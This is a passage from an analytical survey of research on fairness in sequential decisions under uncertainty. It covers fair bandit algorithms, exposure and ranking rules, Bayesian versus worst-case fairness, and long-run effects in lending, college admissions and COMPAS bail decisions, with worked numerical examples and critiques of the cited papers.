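C = (2 D_max + 1)² / (2 ε₂²) × ln(2/δ)

people from each, where D_max is the largest distance between any two groups' rewards. The lottery is smoothly fair whatever the truth is. Afterwards, the firm switches to the algorithm above.

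With ε₂ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and D_max = 0.2, C is about 362 hires per group. Five groups would need at least 1,810 hires, which would take 18 years for a firm that hires 100 people a year. The firm also does not know D_max in advance. If it assumes the maximum of 1 to be safe, C rises to about 1,660 hires per group. The method is more realistic for a website that makes thousands of choices a day.

The guarantee is also loose. The theorem allows a slack of 2ε₂, although the paper's introduction gives it as ε₂. For two groups 0.2 apart, the selection probabilities may therefore differ by 0.6, while under calibrated fairness they would differ by 0.2. The proof is only a sketch, and its formula for C controls the error for one group at one moment, but the definition covers every group in every round. The standard fix would lengthen the exploration phase by a logarithmic factor.

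The second half of the theorem bounds total fairness regret by (kT)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A longer exploration phase adds regret at the start but reduces errors in every later round, and the bound comes from balancing these effects. The bound on average fairness regret per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), so a thousand times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller.

A strictly proper scoring rule penalises forecasts so that the penalty is lowest, on average, when the forecaster states the true probabilities. If we treat selection probabilities as a forecast of which arm will win, minimising this penalty produces calibrated fairness. However, a firm cannot compute the penalty directly because it never sees how the rejected candidates would have done.

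The other result concerns dueling bandits, where the decision maker tries two arms and sees only which did better. It assumes that each arm i has a quality v_i and beats arm j with probability v_i / (v_i + v_j). The chance that an arm is the best is then its share of the total quality, so arms with qualities 3, 2 and 1 should get 50%, 33% and 17% of the choices. The bound on fairness regret rises to k^(4/3) T^(2/3).

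The paper contains no experiments and no lower bound on fairness regret, so it does not establish whether T^(2/3) is the best possible rate.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, use the example of a music website that promotes albums on its front page. An ordinary bandit algorithm finds the album with the most clicks and then shows almost nothing else, even if other albums are nearly as popular. They propose choosing a merit function f and showing each album in proportion to f(μ), where μ is its average reward.

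How exposure is divided depends strongly on the choice of f. With averages of 0.9 and 0.6, the better arm gets 60% of the exposure if f(μ) = μ, 77% if f(μ) = exp(4μ), and 95% if f(μ) = exp(10μ). The theory does not specify f, so whoever applies it must decide how much a difference in quality should matter.

Wang and colleagues call the 2017 paper perhaps the most relevant earlier work, but they wrongly describe its rule as a special case of theirs, with f(μ) = μ. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, calibrated fairness requires a 65/35 split, while f(μ) = μ gives 60/40. No other merit function would work in general. Calibrated fairness requires 60/40, a ratio of 1.5, both for averages of 0.9 and 0.7 and for averages of 0.7 and 0.5. Any merit function that reproduced both splits would give 0.9 and 0.5 a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, but calibrated fairness requires 70/30,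 or about 2.33.

Their algorithms learn faster. Fairness regret grows like √(kT), up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the merit function f, so running a thousand times as many rounds reduces the average regret per round about 32-fold. They attribute the improvement over 2017 partly to dropping the requirement of smooth fairness in every round. The merit function must stay above some positive minimum and must not be too steep. They show that if either condition fails, fairness regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

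They also prove that their "reward regret" grows like √(kT), but they measure it against the best fair rule instead of the best arm. Regret defined this way would not include the steady loss of reward in the 60/40 example, although the firm would still incur it.

In one experiment, they turned the 14 classes of a yeast data set into arms. After two million rounds, conventional algorithms had given one arm nearly all the exposure, although another was only slightly worse, while the fair algorithms had given each arm close to its intended share. On click records from Yahoo's news page, the fair algorithms also had much lower fairness regret than conventional ones, even though popularity changed over time, contrary to the theory's assumption.

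### Ranking by the chance of being best

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) is closer to calibrated fairness. It considers an employer or website that must rank candidates without knowing their merit. A ranking rule is fully fair if each candidate's probability of being placed in the top k is at least the probability, under the employer's beliefs, that the candidate belongs there. Thompson sampling achieves this by drawing a possible merit for each candidate from those beliefs and ranking the candidates by the values drawn. The employer may instead guarantee only a fraction φ of the required probability.

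Singh and colleagues cite the 2017 paper only for smooth fairness, although calibrated fairness is closer to their ranking rule. The two rules differ in what they treat as uncertain. Suppose the firm knows that the groups succeed 70% and 50% of the time. The ranking rule always puts the first group on top if merit means the group's success rate, because nothing is uncertain. If merit means how this particular candidate will perform, the firm is still uncertain, and the ranking rule gives a 60/40 split, as calibrated fairness does.

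Both rules ignore how much better one option is than another. Singh and colleagues discuss a "moonshot" candidate with a 1% chance of enormous merit, who can get the top place only 1% of the time, however great that merit would be. They argue that an agency that wants to fund such people should redefine merit, for example as the probability of a breakthrough. Merit could also be redefined for the arm that pays 1.01, but the dispute would then be about how to define merit. The table compares the rules when arm 1 always pays 1.

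| Arm 2 pays | Average | Arm 2's share under meritocratic fairness | Under calibrated fairness | Under exposure with f(μ) = μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with probability 40% | 0.8 | At most 50% | 40% | 44% |
| 1.01 with probability 60% | 0.606 | At most 50% | 60% | 38% |
| 1,000 with probability 1% | 10 | At least 50% | 1% | 91% |

Fair ranking can give an employer a reason to learn more about unfamiliar groups. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a job site knows of one good majority candidate and knows that one of n minority candidates is slightly better, but not which one. A site that maximises profit recommends the known candidate and loses almost nothing. A fair site must pick a minority candidate at random, so with n = 10 it finds the better one only a tenth of the time and has much more to gain from learning who that is.

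They tested the rule on film ratings, where full fairness lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point for comedies and by at most 2% under extreme settings. They then built a paper recommender for the KDD 2020 conference and gave 213 active users a conventional ranking and 248 a fair one. The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. Users with the fair ranking read 28% fewer abstracts on average. Neither this nor any other difference in user activity was statistically significant, but the sample was small, so the experiment does not rule out a real drop in activity.

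### Merit as contribution to a team

Five years after the bandit paper, Dimitrakakis returned to merit with other co-authors in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal et al., 2022). They consider employers and universities that select several people at once, so a person's value depends on who else is selected. They define merit as expected marginal contribution, the average gain in utility from making sure that the person is selected.

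Merit under this measure depends on the decision rule as well as on the person. In their example, Alice and Bob together are worth 2, Alice and Carlos 1, and Carlos and David 1, while every other set is worth nothing. If the employer gives everyone equal chances in a particular way, the measure equals the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory, and Bob and Carlos have equal merit. If the employer never selects David without Alice but otherwise chooses at random, Bob's merit rises above Carlos's, because Carlos has fewer chances to work with David alone.

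A rule counts as meritocratic if it meets two conditions. Adding any one person to every selected set must not raise expected utility. And if one person has a better chance of being selected than another, guaranteeing the first a place and excluding the second must be worth at least as much as the reverse. Always selecting Alice and Bob meets both conditions, as does always selecting the best set in any problem. Always selecting Carlos and David also meets them, though that pair is worth half as much as Alice and Bob, because no single addition or swap raises expected utility.

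This differs greatly from calibrated fairness. An employer may select the same slightly better team every time, which Liu and colleagues objected to in 2017. The later paper does not cite theirs, but it remarks that always choosing one set seems unfair when others are equally good, and it suggests smoother rules as future work.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the idea on simulated admissions to a five-year Norwegian master's programme, using models fitted to real records from 2017 to 2020. The university chose from 200 applicants and valued balanced results across three courses. When it could decide on each applicant separately, maximising utility came close to passing both tests. Requiring men's and women's admission rates to be within 10 percentage points of each other lowered utility and produced more violations of the swap test. Using a single formula based on school grades had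 the same two effects, even without the gender requirement.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has continued in several of these directions without settling on one. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) lists the 2017 paper among related ideas of merit but adopts the ordering requirement of Joseph and colleagues, which must hold for all possible applicants and all rounds at once. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) considers choices that affect several people and guarantees each a fraction of the best reward they could have had. Its explore-first method has fairness regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, which is the same dependence on time as in the 2017 paper, though it defines fairness differently. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) studies an objective that multiplies rewards instead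 of adding them, so one very low reward makes the whole result low. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) combines exposure with contribution by selecting arms in proportion to a variant of the Shapley value, which it has to learn from the total reward of each selected set.

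## Where researchers disagree: averages, worst cases and long-run effects

A decision maker who does not know the true model must decide how seriously to take an unfairness that may not exist. Suppose a bank can choose between two rules. The first leaves a gap of 2 percentage points between two groups' approval rates under every plausible model. The second leaves no gap under models with a total probability of 99%, but a gap of 60 points under the remaining 1%. The second rule's expected gap is 0.6 points, so a bank that averages over its belief will prefer it, while one that prepares for the worst case will prefer the first.

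### Averages and worst cases

Dimitrakakis and colleagues argue that averaging keeps a rule close to balance under likely models and also avoids extreme unfairness under unlikely ones. The second claim depends on the exponent p in their measure. With p = 1, the second rule has the lower average, as above. With p = 2, the expected squared gap is 4 for the first rule and 36 for the second, so the ranking reverses. But if the 60-point gap had a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the second rule's expected squared gap would be 3.6, and it would again rank ahead of the first. Squaring gives severe unfairness more weight but does not rule it out. If the unlikely model turns out to be true, the whole group faces the 60-point gap, however small the gap would have been under the other models.

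The average also depends on whose belief the bank uses. In the COMPAS experiments, every parameter of the prior was one half, a conventional default not based on anyone's knowledge of the defendants. A real bank would choose its own prior, but its applicants would suffer if that prior were wrong. A regulator could prescribe a prior, or require results under several priors, though the paper does not discuss this.

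Chris Russell, Matt Kusner and two co-authors took a different approach in 2017, for cases where experts disagree about causes. A causal model might describe how an applicant's income would have differed if the applicant had belonged to another group. Russell and his co-authors wanted decisions to stay approximately the same after such a change of group under every candidate model. Dimitrakakis and colleagues reply that uncertainty matters even when nobody disputes the causal assumptions, and that a Bayesian approach extends easily to repeated decisions.

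Debmalya Mandal, a co-author of the bandit paper, later worked on worst cases too. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) look for a classifier that is fair on both the training data and a class of reweighted versions of that data. For example, if a lender's records contain few older applicants, one reweighting represents a town with many. In experiments on standard data sets, their classifier stayed fair and accurate under a wider range of such changes than earlier fair classifiers did. They also found that making fairness more robust reduces accuracy. Reweighting cannot represent a kind of applicant who is missing from the records.

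A worst-case rule needs no prior, but somebody still has to choose the set of models. A narrow set may exclude the true model. If the set is very broad, a lottery may be the only exactly fair rule. Within the set, a far-fetched model counts as much as a likely one. New data help only if they remove a model from the set, whereas a Bayesian average changes with every observation.

### Measuring unfairness without acting on it

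Other researchers estimate how unfair a system might be and leave the decision to whoever reads the result. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, study groups that combine several traits, such as Black women born abroad. These groups shrink quickly as traits are added. In a census data set, the smallest group has 9,216 people when they divide the data by gender alone, 963 when they add nationality, and 5 when they also add race.

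One of Foulds and colleagues' measures takes the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome. If none of the five people in the smallest group gets a loan, the estimated ratio is infinite, whatever the lender's policy. They therefore use models in which larger groups inform estimates for smaller ones. The initial estimate for Black women draws on data about women and about Black people, and enough data on Black women can override it. An analyst can then see the full range of plausible values for the measure. In 26 of 32 comparisons, averaging over the posterior predicted each group's outcomes better than a single fitted model did, mostly by small margins.

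In 2020, Disi Ji, Padhraic Smyth and Mark Steyvers developed a related method for cases where few records include outcomes. It also uses the records without outcomes. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, avoid priors. They ask, for example, whether a university's admissions process is unfair to a group, without examining any particular algorithm. Their method predicts admission from the application materials and compares the average prediction for each group. It then corrects the comparison using the prediction errors on fresh records, weighted by how likely each applicant is to belong to each group. This gives a confidence interval for the gap in the whole population. The guarantee holds only for large samples, so the method is least reliable for the small groups that worry Foulds and colleagues.

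Measurement shows a rare but severe possibility that a single average could hide. But a bank that learns the gap is between 0 and 40 points still has to decide whether to use the rule. Rudoler and colleagues explicitly leave out the losses from making decisions fairer.

### What became of Bayesian Fairness

Two papers from 2026 cite *Bayesian Fairness* as a forerunner, but neither adopts its objective. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* caps how much sensitive attributes may influence a model's predictions. In its simulations, a model whose best estimates met the cap often had a more than even chance of exceeding it once the researchers accounted for uncertainty. They conclude that a decision maker who must stay below a legal threshold should aim below it by a margin that depends on the data. They could not distinguish a model with a cap of 0.2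 from one with a cap of 0.5 using data on 5,855 COMPAS defendants, but they could distinguish models with much closer caps using data on 20,800 law students.

This approach uses uncertainty to choose the target but limits only the probability of a violation. The bank's second rule would pass a test that required a 95% chance of a gap below 5 points, and it would still pass if the unlikely gap were 90 points instead of 60.

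O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, depart further from the earlier work. They say that they place beliefs on the rates in the population, whereas Dimitrakakis and colleagues place beliefs on the parameters of a model. This overstates the difference, because the parameters in the 2019 COMPAS experiments were also population rates, namely the probabilities of each group, set of features and outcome.

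The larger difference concerns lotteries. O'Neill and Costello require identical people to receive identical predictions. Their classifier also tests whether its predictions for every subgroup fit the rate it infers from the data. Suppose 100 people have the same recorded features and 50 of them reoffended. Predicting that all of them will reoffend contradicts the evidence, as does predicting that none will. The classifier therefore makes no prediction, whereas a Bayesian fair rule might draw lots. On three data sets, including COMPAS, the classifier was more accurate than the comparison models on the subgroups it made predictions for. But a court must still release or detain the people who receive no prediction, so another decision maker has to handle the hardest cases.

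### Planning over future beliefs

Researchers also disagree about how far ahead a fair decision maker should look. A bank's decisions determine what it learns, so the best rule for today's applicants may be a poor one over several years. *Bayesian Fairness* sets out the long-run problem as maximising

E[ Σ_t (1 − λ)U_t − λF_t ],

where U_t is the utility in round t and F_t is that round's deviation from fairness. The value of holding a belief β_t then satisfies

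V(β_t) = max_π { E[(1 − λ)U_t − λF_t] + Σ P(β_{t+1}) V(β_{t+1}) }.

The first term is what a rule achieves now. The second is the value of each belief the bank might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely the rule is to lead to that belief.

Suppose λ = 0 and a bank considers two applicants of an unfamiliar kind, one after the other. It believes their shared repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. A repaid loan earns 100 and a default loses 160, so the first loan has an expected profit of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 160 = −4. A bank that looks one step ahead refuses the first applicant, learns nothing, and refuses the second for the same reason. But if the bank lends to the first applicant and is repaid, its estimate of the repayment rate rises from 60% to 75%, and the second loan has an expected profit of 35. If the first applicant defaults, the bank refuses the second. Lending to the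 first applicant therefore has an expected profit of −4 + 0.6 × 35 = 17 over the two rounds.

This calculation soon becomes impossible. Each application can end in refusal, repayment or default, which gives about 3.5 billion possible sequences over 20 applications. Many of these sequences lead the bank to the same belief if all applicants are alike, but far fewer do if it must learn about 141 combinations of features. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore optimise one step at a time. They say this shortcut accounts for the value of the information gained in one step, but their algorithm's objective has no term for it.

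### COMPAS with missing outcomes

They tested the shortcut on the COMPAS records under a restriction that resembles bail, in which the program learned a defendant's outcome and group only if it released that defendant. The Bayesian rule remained robust, while the marginal rule got worse. The Bayesian rule performed better even at λ = 0, where fairness had no weight.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues presume that the Bayesian rule did better because it accounts for uncertainty. That cannot be the whole explanation at λ = 0, where both approaches have the same objective and exact optimisation would produce the same rule. The advantage probably comes from the Bayesian program's random draw of 16 models, which makes it explore by accident.

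Suppose the court has released five similar defendants and two of them stayed out of trouble. With the paper's prior, the estimated chance that the next one will do so is 42%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The marginal rule releases no more defendants of this kind, so its estimate never changes. The Bayesian program averages 16 random draws. That average has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so it exceeds 50% about 4% of the time, and the program then releases a defendant and learns from the outcome. With a single draw, as in Thompson sampling, it would explore far more. Random gradient steps may also have made the Bayesian program's rule less decisive.

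If this explanation is right, the advantage at λ = 0 should disappear as the number of sampled models grows, and a marginal rule with some deliberate exploration should catch up. The paper tests neither prediction.

### Decisions that change people

In the examples so far, decisions change only what the bank or court knows. Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations*, consider a college whose admissions also change later applicants' chances. Applicants belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, and ability has the same distribution in both. An advantaged student's chance of graduating equals their ability, while a disadvantaged student's chance is their ability multiplied by a bias factor s, where s = 1 means no bias. The college has a fixed number of places and sets an admission threshold for each group to produce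 as many graduates as possible.

The paper considers two ways admissions might affect the bias. Under "representation", s rises when the college admits more disadvantaged students, who become role models. Under "relative success", s rises when the admitted disadvantaged students do well compared with the others, because poor results reinforce stereotypes.

The table applies the paper's formulas, with s = 0.9, to 10,000 applicants competing for 1,500 places. Of these applicants, 30% are disadvantaged. The college's decisions account for 30% of the next bias factor, and outside influences for the rest.

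| | Same threshold for both groups | Same admission rate for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates from this year's intake | 1,354 | 1,346 |
| Next year's s under representation | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Next year's s under relative success | 0.98 | 0.97 |

If bias depends on representation, equal admission rates produce eight fewer graduates this year but remove the bias. If the college then applies one threshold to everybody, next year's intake produces about 1,388 graduates, compared with 1,348 if it had used a single threshold from the start. If bias depends on relative success, equal admission rates also produce eight fewer graduates this year, but they leave the bias slightly worse. To reduce it, the college should set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that many people would call this unfair whatever its later effects.

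They measure a policy's fairness by adding up the bias factors it produces, with less weight on later years. This distinguishes a policy that discriminates for 19 years out of 20 from one that discriminates only in the first year, which a measure of the final state alone would not do. An earlier workshop paper, *Policy Fairness in Sequential Allocations under Bias Dynamics* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), concluded that the real conflict is between the short and the long term, and that fairness and utility do not conflict in the long run. The 2023 experiments support this, since policies that gave more weight to the future produced fewer graduates in the first year but more graduates and more fairness over 150 years.

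There are two reasons for caution. First, the model assumes equal ability, so removing bias always enlarges the pool of good students, and a college that cares about the future has a selfish reason to do it. Second, the researchers scored each policy using its own weight on the future. Policies that put more weight on later years got more credit for those years, when there was less bias, so part of the improvement may come from the scoring.

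They then assumed that the college must learn how its decisions affect the bias. The college drew three or five possible models from its belief and chose the action with either the best average value or the best worst-case value. A third version used Thompson sampling. Over 500 rounds, one of the averaging policies did best in five of six comparisons. The exception was fairness under representation, where one worst-case policy came first and the other last. This is some evidence for averaging, but all these policies tried to maximise graduates, so fairness changed only as a side effect. The policies differed very little in the number of graduates.

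In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), including Yang Liu, who co-wrote both 2017 papers, require the decision maker to keep the total disparity between groups below a limit while maximising total reward. The disparity can be in decisions or in the share of each group that is qualified, which changes only when the population does. Their main algorithm tries actions that might turn out well and learns from the results. Over K repetitions of the whole decision process, its total shortfalls in reward and fairness grow like √K, so 100 times as many repetitions reduce the average shortfalls tenfold. The proof assumes that rewards, disparities and population changes depend linearly on a known set of features, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold for real populations.

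In simulations based partly on census data, they compared this algorithm with rules that considered only the present, including one that minimised the worse-off group's current losses. In one simulation, accepting more people brought higher rewards at first but made later applicants less qualified. The long-run algorithm received less reward at first but ended with more qualified people in both groups. In the census-based simulation, the rule that protected the worse-off group in each round made the groups' qualification rates diverge over time.

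Segal and colleagues reply that a college can reach such policies without any fairness requirement, by giving more weight to the future. That holds in their model because reducing bias produces more graduates. It need not hold for a lender whose most profitable long-run policy leaves one group behind.

### Who pays for exploration

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, object that *Bayesian Fairness* addresses only uncertainty about the model, and that its compatibility with anti-discrimination law is unclear. The first objection applies more to the one-step algorithm than to the long-run objective, which accounts for outcomes the bank never sees. The second is harder to answer, because a random rule can accept one applicant and refuse another with identical features, and the refused applicant may have a legal claim even if the rule is fair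 to groups over time. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which random strategies overtook a fixed rule only after 50 rounds.

They simulated a lender over ten quarters. Some of its strategies made extra loans to applicants near the borderline, for example to a person with an estimated repayment chance of 55%, give or take 10 points, when the usual minimum was 60%. These strategies performed much like the one that made no such loans. A different method, which counted estimated profits on refused loans, reduced the gaps between groups at little or no cost when the data understated some applicants' ability to repay. This result is hard to interpret because the paper first defines utility so that refusing a good borrower counts as a loss, but its training formula credits the lender with the profit the refused loan would have made.

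Exploratory loans cost the lender money, and a borrower who defaults may be worse off than if the bank had refused. Other applicants lose out only if the number of loans is fixed. A college with 1,500 places must turn somebody away for each student it admits as an experiment. When a court releases a defendant to learn more, the risk falls on possible victims. Refusing a good borrower by lottery may improve balance, but the bank doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid.

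A decision maker that never explores also harms good applicants from groups it has wrongly judged unqualified. Yin and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate a long-run policy without trying it on real people, and that temporary unfairness may be hard to justify to those affected. Their limit on total disparity, like the 2019 sum over all rounds, allows worse treatment now in exchange for better treatment later, but the people refused this year may never apply again.
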